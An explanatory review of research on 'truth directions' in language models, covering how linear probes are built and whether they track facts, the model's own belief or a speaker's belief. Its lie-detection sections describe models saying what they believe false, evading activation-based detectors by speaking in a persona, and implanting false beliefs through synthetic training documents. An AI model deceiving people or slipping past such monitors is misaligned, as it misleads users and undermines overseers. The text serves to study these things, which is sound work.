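# Whose truth do truth directions in language models represent: the facts, the model's belief or a speaker's belief?

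## What is a truth direction, and whose truth could it carry?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into long lists of numbers before they reply. A truth direction is a direction in the space of these numbers along which true statements separate from false ones. Since about 2022, researchers have shown that a very simple classifier can use these numbers to tell, often with high accuracy, whether the sentence a model has just processed is true. They disagree about whether the classifier detects the facts themselves, the model's own estimate of the facts, or the opinion of whoever appears to be speaking in the text. These usually agree, but they differ when the model is mistaken and when it reads or writes the words of someone who is mistaken. Anyone who hopes to catch a model lying by inspecting its internals therefore needs to know which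 one the classifier detects.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which becomes five tokens and five vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. In this example, "Angels" should be among the most probable.

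The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces about 2.6 million numbers.

In these models, information flows only from earlier words to later ones. In "The earth is round", the vector for "The" therefore cannot hold anything about roundness. The model has access to the whole claim only at the end of the sentence, so most researchers look for truth in the activations over the last token, often the full stop.

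### Building a probe

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, whose only input is one activation vector. To build one, a researcher collects statements with known labels, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). The researcher runs each statement through the model, saves the vector at one layer and one token, then fits the probe on some of the statements and tests it on the rest.

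The plainest way to fit a probe is to take the average vector of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtract the average vector of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The truth direction θ is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. If each activation had only two numbers, and the true statements averaged (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), θ would be (3, 1). A new statement with activation (4, 1) would be at (1.5, −0.5) relative to the midpoint of the two averages, (2.5, 1.5). Its score along θ would be 3 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 4. Because the score is positive, the statement would be classified as true.

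Logistic regression, the other common method, searches for the direction instead of computing it in one step. It assigns each activation h a probability

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1; the score of 4 above becomes 0.98. The penalty for a statement with label y (1 for true, 0 for false) is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. Here w is the truth direction. Many researchers first subtract the average activation from every vector, which makes b unnecessary. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for instance, fit a separate w of this kind at every layer of the model.

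Logistic regression and the difference of means can return different directions from the same data. A model might store truth along one direction and an unrelated property, such as a city's size, along another that is not quite at right angles to it. Logistic regression would then tilt its direction to cancel the interference, which improves classification. The difference of means does not tilt as long as the unrelated property varies equally among true and false statements, so it may lie closer to the direction the model uses even if it classifies slightly worse.

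### The standard method and its later use

The approach largely took its present form from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. Earlier probes had performed well on the topics of their training data but failed on sentences containing the word "not", which suggested that they had detected something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore used fixed templates to write simple statements about the location of cities, the meaning of Spanish words and the relative size of numbers, along with negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or". They kept to claims that the models very likely knew.

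In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. The separation also carried over between topics. A probe trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy. The probability of the text alone does not explain this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model gives the highest probability is France, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on data like this.

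They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it false statements about Spanish words, added the truth direction to its activations, and checked whether it then labeled the statements TRUE. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, the difference-of-means direction from the city data (with negations) scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33, although the two probes were about equally accurate as classifiers. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model relies on the direction it finds.

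Later researchers have used truth directions found in one model or setting to take measurements in others. *Social Priors* (2026) fits one direction on the open model Qwen3-32B and applies it unchanged inside 15 models, including versions of Qwen with further training. On 200 new statements, the direction reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one: 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one.) In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) train their probe on plain statements using Marks and Tegmark's protocol, then apply it while models speak in character.

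Any result about a truth direction holds for a particular layer, prompt and training set. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on affirmative city statements is nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onwards. On the negated versions, however, it almost always ranks false statements above true ones between layers 4 and 10. One direction works for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changes the direction, so much that the new one is nearly at right angles to the old one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model contains many truth directions, some of which work across most subjects while others work for only one kind of truth. "The" truth direction is therefore a convenient shorthand.

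Researchers also give their probes different names, and we can't tell from the formulas which name is right. Marks and Tegmark use the word "truth". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, use much the same calculation but call the result a "belief probe" and interpret its output as the model's degree of belief. They acknowledge that such a probe might instead pick up how common a belief is, or what a person mentioned in the text would think.

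### Many speakers in one model

A probe might pick up someone else's opinion because of how developers train language models. In pretraining, the main phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Its training text has millions of authors, who disagree. Some are astronomers and some are astrologers, and a passage by one may quote the other.

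An astronomer who follows Ptolemy, the Greek scholar who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, might write a treatise that describes the Earth at rest. In that treatise, "The Sun goes round the" should continue with "Earth". A model that relied on modern astronomy would predict this text badly. To predict it well, the model has to represent what the writer believes, which may have little to do with the facts. Facts still help with prediction because many writers are right about most things, so the facts shape what they write.

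False statements also tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that calls the moon landing a hoax. A model that represents this claim as false can assign a higher probability to the text later calling the Earth flat. Separating true statements from false ones is therefore useful to a text predictor for reasons unrelated to honesty, because it helps identify the kind of text being predicted. A model can generalise from such regularities to a persona, a type of speaker with typical beliefs and style, which it can infer from a few lines and then imitate.

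Chat models go through a second phase of training, called post-training, in which developers train the model to answer as a helpful and honest assistant. This default assistant replies when no prompt asks for another character, but the model can still play other characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gave three chat models the one-line instruction "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer" and asked them whether the Earth travels around the Sun once each year. All three gave the astronomer's answer, though they answered such questions correctly as assistants. A single model's activations can therefore produce answers for speakers who contradict each other, whether or not the default assistant is itself just one more role, which is a theoretical question.

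### Three readings of one direction

The Ptolemaic astronomer says, "The Sun goes round the Earth." A probe trained on statements about city locations and Spanish vocabulary reads the model's activations over the final full stop. Should it classify the sentence as true or false?

According to the *world-fact reading*, a truth direction represents whether a statement is true in the world, as far as the activations contain that information. The sentence is false, so it should fall on the false side, whoever says it. Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to show how a direction could follow the facts even where the model itself does not. A man forecasts share prices by relying entirely on an uncle whose predictions are always wrong. He reverses each prediction, so his forecasts are perfect but don't match what his uncle believes. A probe is in the nephew's position. It is trained to match the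 labels, and it will use any information in the activations that helps, whether or not the model uses that information the same way.

The *model-belief reading* holds that the direction carries the model's own credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1), including its errors. If a model knows its astronomy, the sentence about the Sun should again fall on the false side. But suppose a weaker model, when asked directly, answers that the Sun does go round the Earth. The sentence should then fall on the true side under the model-belief reading, but still on the false side under the world-fact reading, provided the activations hold enough information to work out the answer. Levinstein and Herrmann, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for a pattern of activity to count as representing something: it must carry information about the thing, the model must use it, and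 it must be capable of being wrong. A direction that never shared the model's mistakes would therefore be hard to describe as the model's belief.

On the *speaker-belief reading*, the direction carries what some source takes to be true. The source might be the author of the text, a character in it, or the persona the model is playing. The astronomer thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, so his sentence should fall on the true side even in a model that would correct it a moment later as the default assistant. This reading has several versions, because a text can have several sources at once. If a modern historian quotes the astronomer to explain his error, the author and the character disagree, and a defender of the reading has to say whose belief the direction carries.

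A model might represent the facts, its own belief and a speaker's belief along different directions, and a probe might pick up a blend of them. The question is which of the three a probe trained in a given way mostly tracks when they conflict.

### Why plain statements cannot decide

In the standard training data, the facts, the model's beliefs and a typical author's beliefs agree. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, the model gives it a high credence, and nearly anyone who might have written it believes it. "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false, and the model and a typical author both judge it false. Let f(s) be the truth value of a statement s, m(s) the truth value the model assigns to it, and a(s) the truth value a typical author would assign to it. If f(s) = m(s) = a(s) for every statement in the training set, a direction that follows any one of them fits the labels equally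 well, so logistic regression can't use the labels to distinguish them, even with another ten thousand statements of the same kind.

Marks and Tegmark's careful choice of data makes this worse, in a sense. They chose statements that the models were likely to know, which removes cases where the model and the facts disagree. The statements were also uncontroversial, which removes cases where opinion and the facts disagree. They acknowledge that they cannot use these data to distinguish true statements from "widely believed" ones, or from ones that educated people believe.

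Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would give a probe excellent results on ordinary data, including "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". They also point out that a probe learns to predict labels, which come from people. In one dataset they examined, the statement that humans have five senses is labeled true, which is debatable at best. Where the labels repeat a common error, a direction that follows common opinion will score higher than one that follows the facts. Methods that work without labels, such as contrast-consistent search, have the same problem, because exactly one of "most people believe this" and its denial holds, just as with "this is true" and its denial.

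A test needs statements on which the facts, the model's beliefs and the speaker's beliefs differ. An invented example uses 100 statements that a probe has not seen. Fifty appear in texts by a truthful author who is right about every one, and 50 in texts by a character who believes the opposite of every fact. Each group contains 25 true and 25 false statements, and the model is wrong about 5 statements in each group. We can then score three idealised probes against the facts.

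| What the probe follows | Truthful author (of 50) | Contrary character (of 50) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The model's credence | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| The speaker's belief | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The truthful author's half barely helps to tell the three kinds of probe apart. A probe that follows the facts and one that follows the speaker both get a perfect score on it, and a probe that follows the model's credence differs from them on only 5 statements. The total is misleading too. A probe that always follows the speaker gets 50 out of 100, the score expected from guessing, so an experimenter who reported only the overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the probe had found nothing. The character's half shows the difference, because this probe scores zero there, while one that guessed would score about 25.

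Real probes make errors of their own, so a probe that follows the facts but misreads 5 statements in each half would also score 45 and 45. An experimenter can distinguish it from a probe that follows the model by checking which statements it gets wrong. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose 5 statements out of 50, so if the probe's errors in one half are exactly the 5 statements the model is wrong about, chance is not a plausible explanation. An overlap of 2 or 3 would be weaker evidence, and the experimenter would want many more of the model's mistakes before drawing a conclusion.

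Ying and colleagues note that a probe trained on one kind of statement may capture several directions. If a probe gave equal weight to the facts and to the speaker's belief, the two signals would reinforce each other in the author's half, for a score of roughly 50, and cancel in the character's half, for a score of roughly 25. A middling score on the character's statements could therefore mean that the probe mixes the two signals or that it fails to transfer to that kind of text, and the score alone would not be enough to tell which.

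### What a lie detector would detect

Most of the practical interest in truth directions comes from lie detection. Lying is usually defined as stating something one believes to be false. Berger (2026) explains in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that researchers build lie detectors by applying truth probes to a model's own output and flagging the output when the model's activations mark it as false. Whether the flag indicates a lie depends on whether the truth direction represents the facts, the model's belief or a speaker's belief.

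Suppose a chat model gives the wrong date for a battle because it believes that date is right. A probe that follows the facts flags the answer, and an auditor may accuse the model of lying when it has only made a mistake. A probe that follows the model's credence correctly does not flag it as a lie. Suppose instead that the model has slipped into the role of the Ptolemaic astronomer and tells a student that the Sun goes round the Earth. Probes that follow the facts or the model's credence both flag this statement, but one that follows the speaker's belief does not, because the astronomer believes what he says. If truth directions represent the speaker's belief, a model can evade the detector by playing someone who believes the falsehood.

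Von Klinski and colleagues count the astronomer's answer as a lie, though some would disagree because the model is only playing a part. Their reason is safety, since a user who receives false medical advice is harmed just as much whether the model set out to deceive or was in character as a medieval physician. They measure lies against the model's default belief, which is what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Experimenters can score answers against this standard, but it doesn't establish whether any direction in the activations follows it.

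The same uncertainty affects the evaluation of the detectors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that a fair test requires models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They trained 13 such models and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs. Activation-based detectors had worked well on ordinary models told to lie, but all of them did much worse on these 13. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Even a probe that tracked a model's credence perfectly would miss some deception, because a model can mislead without saying anything false. Berger found that some open models do this reliably.

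## When the model is wrong, does the direction follow the facts or the model?

A probe's only input is a vector of activations, so it can do no better than chance on questions the model has no information about, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even. This is compatible with the world-fact reading, which therefore differs from the model-belief reading only when the model gets something wrong even though its activations hold enough information to get it right.

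### When a probe beats the model's answer

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that seems to fit. Asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a language model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" a probability of 0.20, but a probe on its activations picked "no". Sting is a singer whose band was called The Police, so the probe was right. Some researchers had taken disagreements like this to mean that the model knows the answer but gives a different one.

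Liu and colleagues checked how often that description holds for two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false assertions). They compared each model's preferred answer with the output of a linear probe trained on labeled answers from the same dataset. The table shows the percentage correct for each.

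| Questions | GPT2-XL, own answers | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, own answers | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes always did better, though only by about one point on BoolQ. Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "*deception*", a term they took from others and use without making any claim about intentions, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In *heterogeneity*, the model and the probe are each better on a different subset of the questions. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors of their own. On the other two datasets, most disagreements arose because the model or the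 probe was unsure.

Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration, the match between a forecaster's confidence and how often the forecaster is right. If a model is 95% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right, a probe trained on labels will learn to output about 0.6 for such questions. That number is better calibrated, but it doesn't show that the model's internal credence was 0.6.

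The comparison also favored the probes, because they had been trained on labeled answers and the models had not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the original model on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. On CREAK, the original models' answers were barely more accurate than chance, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the results. A model's answer is poor evidence of what it believes if the model can't handle the question's format.

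These models are far weaker than current ones, so the proportions are mainly of historical interest, but the same gap appears in newer models. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model specially trained in forecasting. Their probes gave much better calibrated probabilities than the model's own forecasts, as they did in two other models. Such a probe is like the nephew in Levinstein and Herrmann's analogy, since it makes good forecasts from information that the model has but does not fully use when it answers.

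Levinstein and Herrmann explain why we shouldn't assume that a probe's probabilities are the model's credences. Training penalizes the probe for the probabilities it outputs, and the model has no part in that process. Contrast-consistent search, the method that works without labels, shows how far apart the two can be. It takes a statement and its negation, to which the probe assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and it minimizes

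(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is smallest when one of them is close to 0. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, even when the model is unsure.

### Why a text predictor might track the truth

There may also be no belief for a probe to find. Some sceptics argue that a language model only predicts the next token and so doesn't know anything. Levinstein and Herrmann think this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Natural selection favored leaving more descendants rather than holding true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped their ancestors survive. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict the next token.

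Representing facts helps a language model when the best output depends on them. A model that has stored the chemical symbol for gold will better predict what follows "The chemical symbol for gold is", whereas the next word after "Once upon a" is probably "time" whatever the facts. But even where truth matters, a model could do well by memorizing many separate phrases, without any general way of marking statements as true or false. Researchers therefore have to look inside a given model to find out whether it has developed one.

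They may then find something that only correlates with truth, as happened with the early probes that failed on negated statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced these probes, and Levinstein and Herrmann tested the same kind on LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta. On simple negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six probes they first tested did worse than chance. Even after they added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, the probes did poorly on negated scientific facts.

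### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a later paper by the same two philosophers, proposes four conditions that a pattern of activations should meet before we call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Beliefs can be false, but Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition by arguing that we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and false beliefs would not explain it. They also draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that someone trying to understand speakers of an unknown language has to assume they are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before working out where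 they are wrong.

*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the decoded belief. Coherence is not enough by itself. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied contrast-consistent search to LLaMA-30B, their linear probes satisfied the formula above almost perfectly, with losses of 0.002 to 0.004, but their accuracy was only 53% to 56%.

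*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this requirement as partly practical. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, but then researchers couldn't read its beliefs on a subject they hadn't already studied.

*Use* requires that, when the model generates text, it relies on the pattern the way one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the hypothetical example of a customer who wants to save money and can buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. An experimenter changes the model's activations so that it represents "75 is bigger than 50" as false. If the model then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper option, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief about numbers.

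Of the four criteria, use best distinguishes a direction that follows the model's beliefs from one that follows the facts. Accuracy can't distinguish them, because a probe that followed the facts would score at least as well as one that followed the model's beliefs. A direction that followed the facts would also be coherent and represent the same kind of thing in every subject. But it could do so without affecting anything the model writes, and then it would not be the model's belief. The forecasting probes might have found a direction like this.

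Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the main activations and on the output of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, reliably changed the model's behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate, and the direction worked across subjects when the training data were diverse. Single attention heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays.

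Steering shows that a direction affects behavior, but a direction that followed the facts could do that too. A direction that affects behavior and is wrong when the model is wrong would be stronger evidence for the model-belief reading. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes close to showing this. It studies retraction, in which a model gives an answer and then admits that the answer was wrong. The models' activations tended to represent an answer as correct if the model kept it and as incorrect if the model retracted it, even when this didn't match the facts. Steering a model towards "correct" suppressed retraction. Steering it towards "incorrect" strongly encouraged retraction, and often led the model to generate more information, such as a person's birthplace, that it could use to check the answer. A direction that followed the facts wouldn't explain why a model stands by a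 false answer.

Evidence about use can also come from behavior alone. Herrmann and Levinstein thought that models did too little for researchers to infer stable beliefs from their actions, but *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds the idea of belief useful for predicting what highly capable models do. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that each output reflects imperfectly, then tests whether a model's decisions are consistent with one another in tasks that include screening for kidney disease and playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Combining this method with probing would help here, because a probe that followed the model's beliefs should agree with the beliefs inferred from its decisions, even when those beliefs are false.

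### Statements on which the model has no view

Some apparent mistakes may not reflect beliefs at all. A model has no basis for a belief about "The city of Velmora is in Tandria", because both places are invented, but a two-class probe must still label the sentence true or false. The probe may even do so with high confidence, because a linear probe's score depends only on where the activation lies along one direction. A researcher could then mistake the label for a false belief.

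Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore trained a probe with three classes: true, false and neither. Across 16 open models, they found a third kind of signal, distinct from those for true and false. This suggests that having no view is different from being undecided. A model might reasonably have a credence of 0.5 when its evidence is equally strong on both sides, but it has no evidence about Velmora, and a single line from false to true has no separate position for a lack of evidence.

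*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also tests statements that are neither true nor false. It treats calibrated probe probabilities as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a statement, not as direct observations of a single hidden credence.

### Training a model on false facts

The clearest way to separate the two readings is to make a model wrong on purpose and see whether the truth direction changes with it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had another model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the combined set, usually with one false claim at a time. One model,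 for example, learned that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

They then trained a new probe on the altered model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the false claim. They checked that the probe also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. Finally, they tested it on questions about the false claim, each presented once with the real answer and once with the implanted answer. They counted a question as a success for the implanted belief only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real answer as false.

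The success rate was high for most claims, which is hard to explain by forgetting alone. If training had only erased the real answer, the probe's results on the two copies would have been random and independent, producing this double reversal only a quarter of the time. The direction changed with the model even though the facts about cakes stayed the same.

The model's behavior changed too. The cake model used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the higher temperature affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Most implanted beliefs also survived when a second model argued against them for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference in tests on Qwen3-32B, which changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

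How well this worked depended on how plausible the claim was. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter kind of probe, which the last column of the table covers.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Standard probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly accepts it | Misses all of them |
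| Event before the training data end | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly accepts it | Misses 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly accepts it | Detects it |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often rejects it | Detects it |

The first row does little to distinguish the two readings, because the model had never learned the real outcome and often already treated the false one as plausible. The standard probe moved least for the obvious errors, where the model's own behavior was also least consistent, as the model-belief reading predicts. For example, the gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

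*Layer of Truth* (2025) supports the general result. It varies the share of false examples in a model's further training and finds that even small amounts can cause lasting changes in how the model represents well-established facts, though the effect depends on the layer and the size of the model. But *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that such training also makes true and false statements harder to separate in general. Some of a probe's errors on an altered model may therefore come from this poorer separation, so it matters that Slocum and colleagues checked their probes on unrelated statements.

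### Whether the facts remain in the activations

A defender of the world-fact reading could still say that the direction follows the best information in the activations, and that training replaced good information with bad. The stricter probe used by Slocum and colleagues bears on this objection. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added 20 topics that they did not implant. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, then tested it on the one left out. The training data therefore included many labeled cases in which the model was wrong, whereas the data for the standard probes included none.

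The stricter probes detected both the subtle and the obvious errors, so something in the activations still distinguished them from the truth. But the standard probes mostly classified the subtle errors as true, so the standard direction followed the model rather than the facts. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of probe came from models of different sizes, and the smaller model had learned 40 claims at once. Still, it suggests that the answer depends on the training labels. A probe trained only where the model is right tends to repeat the model's mistakes, whereas one trained on labeled mistakes can learn to correct for them.

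Even the stricter probes may not have been detecting the facts. Slocum and colleagues broke one of them down into more interpretable features and found that it relied partly on signs of falsehood, and partly on whether a statement resembled a hypothetical scenario and whether it seemed normal or surprising. The invented documents used words for surprise unusually often, so the probe could have learned to recognize their style. They also point out that a model may represent an implanted claim differently from other claims and still believe it.

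The standard direction can also change with a claim that the model readily gives up, which makes it harder to call the direction the model's belief. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant the false claims with only a persuasive prompt, and this too reversed the standard probe, but the implanted beliefs often collapsed under pressure. For example, one prompt told the model that Kansas voters had passed an amendment in August 2022 to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, when in fact they had rejected it. When told to rely on common sense and say what it actually believed, the prompted model gave the real result, while a model trained on false documents still said that the amendment had passed.

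Training on falsehoods doesn't always change what a model says. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a prompt described the claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model answered truthfully. They suspect that this training changed only how the model plays a role, not its usual truthful character. But when they trained a model on documents that each began with a warning that the contents were false, it still came to accept all but the obvious errors.

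## Could the direction mark a truthful kind of author instead of a true statement?

The documents that Slocum and colleagues wrote for each false claim agreed with one another. Ordinary training text contradicts itself, and nobody labels its statements as true or false. For example, it may include claims about the safety of COVID vaccines from both the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and InfoWars, a website known for conspiracy theories. A model that only repeated the most frequent claims would not need a general truth direction. One explanation for why models still develop one is that they learn to recognize truthful kinds of author. If so, a probe trained on statements might detect signs of a reliable author rather than the truth of the statement.

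### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) propose this explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They count a text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept. They define untruthful text as plausible misinformation that already exists online, and they exclude errors that a model invents by itself.

They describe the training text as the product of two steps. A persona λ produces agents, and each agent θ produces texts x:

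θ ~ p(θ | λ), x ~ p(x | θ),

where ~ means "is drawn from". An agent is a single source, with its own beliefs and style. A persona is what a group of similar agents share. The BBC and the New York Times both write formally and both hold that COVID vaccines are safe, so they lie close together in the space of possible agents.

Grouping truthful sources matters because no source is right about everything. A model that represented every source separately could learn that one website is right about vaccines and another about planets, but it would not connect the two. If truthful sources share features, a model that groups them can detect those features in a new text and predict that the text will be accurate, even on subjects it has never seen that author write about.

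Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model infers from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is writing, represents this in its activations, and continues the text to match. They also hypothesize that it can do this only if the truthful agents in its training data share features. They do not commit to what these features are, but they mention formality and agreement with certain facts, and they accept that the features might be superficial.

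### Evidence from a chat model

They tested the first part on Alpaca, an early open chat model, using the questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021). The test's 817 questions span 38 categories and check whether models repeat falsehoods common among people.

Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca questions and saved its activations before it began to answer each one. They then used another model to judge whether each answer was truthful, and trained linear probes to predict the verdict from the saved activations. The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65%, better than random guessing. (F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) The score rose as Alpaca processed more of the question. The probe did no better than guessing on the fixed instruction that came before each question. A probe on the finished answer did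 only slightly better than one on the question.

The probe's accuracy reached about 70%, a real but modest improvement over always predicting an untruthful answer. That strategy would be right about 61% of the time, because Alpaca answered only about 39% of a test sample truthfully.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. The questions are largely unrelated, so learning that blood type does not affect personality, for instance, does not help a model explain that one day's weather does not reflect the climate. They also trained a version on untruthful answers, and two control versions on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, ordinary question-answering datasets whose questions have no popular false answers. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. Its last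 column covers 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, a separate collection.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automated judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

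Practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement, because the controls did not help. Truthfulness also improved in whole categories that Joshi and colleagues had left out of the training, and training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%. This is what we would expect if the training mainly switched Alpaca to a truthful persona that it had already learned. (The persona selection model, a later theory, applies similar reasoning to the assistant character itself.)

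The results on the separate questions are weaker. Untruthful training lowered the score more clearly, but truthful training raised it by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 11 points on each score. Alpaca may therefore have learned something specific to TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of TruthfulQA's questions rest on a false assumption and that "no" is often the correct answer. A model could learn to reject these assumptions without learning what truthful authors have in common.

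### What a probe on the question could be detecting

The probe on Alpaca's activations predicted whether Alpaca was about to answer a question truthfully. A question is neither true nor false, so this was not a truth probe in the usual sense, and anything that affects Alpaca's chances of answering truthfully could have helped it. Joshi and colleagues think it probably picks up the style of the question or a false presupposition, such as the one in "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" Alpaca might infer from this wording that an untruthful source is writing, as the persona hypothesis holds, or it might be bad at challenging the wording of a question. *TruthfulQA* also warns that a model can get a question wrong because the question has unusual syntax, not because the model learned a falsehood in training.

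The probe beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so the topic of the question alone doesn't explain the result. But it did much better on economics than on stereotypes, and Joshi and colleagues suggest there may be several small clusters of truthful agents instead of one that covers every subject.

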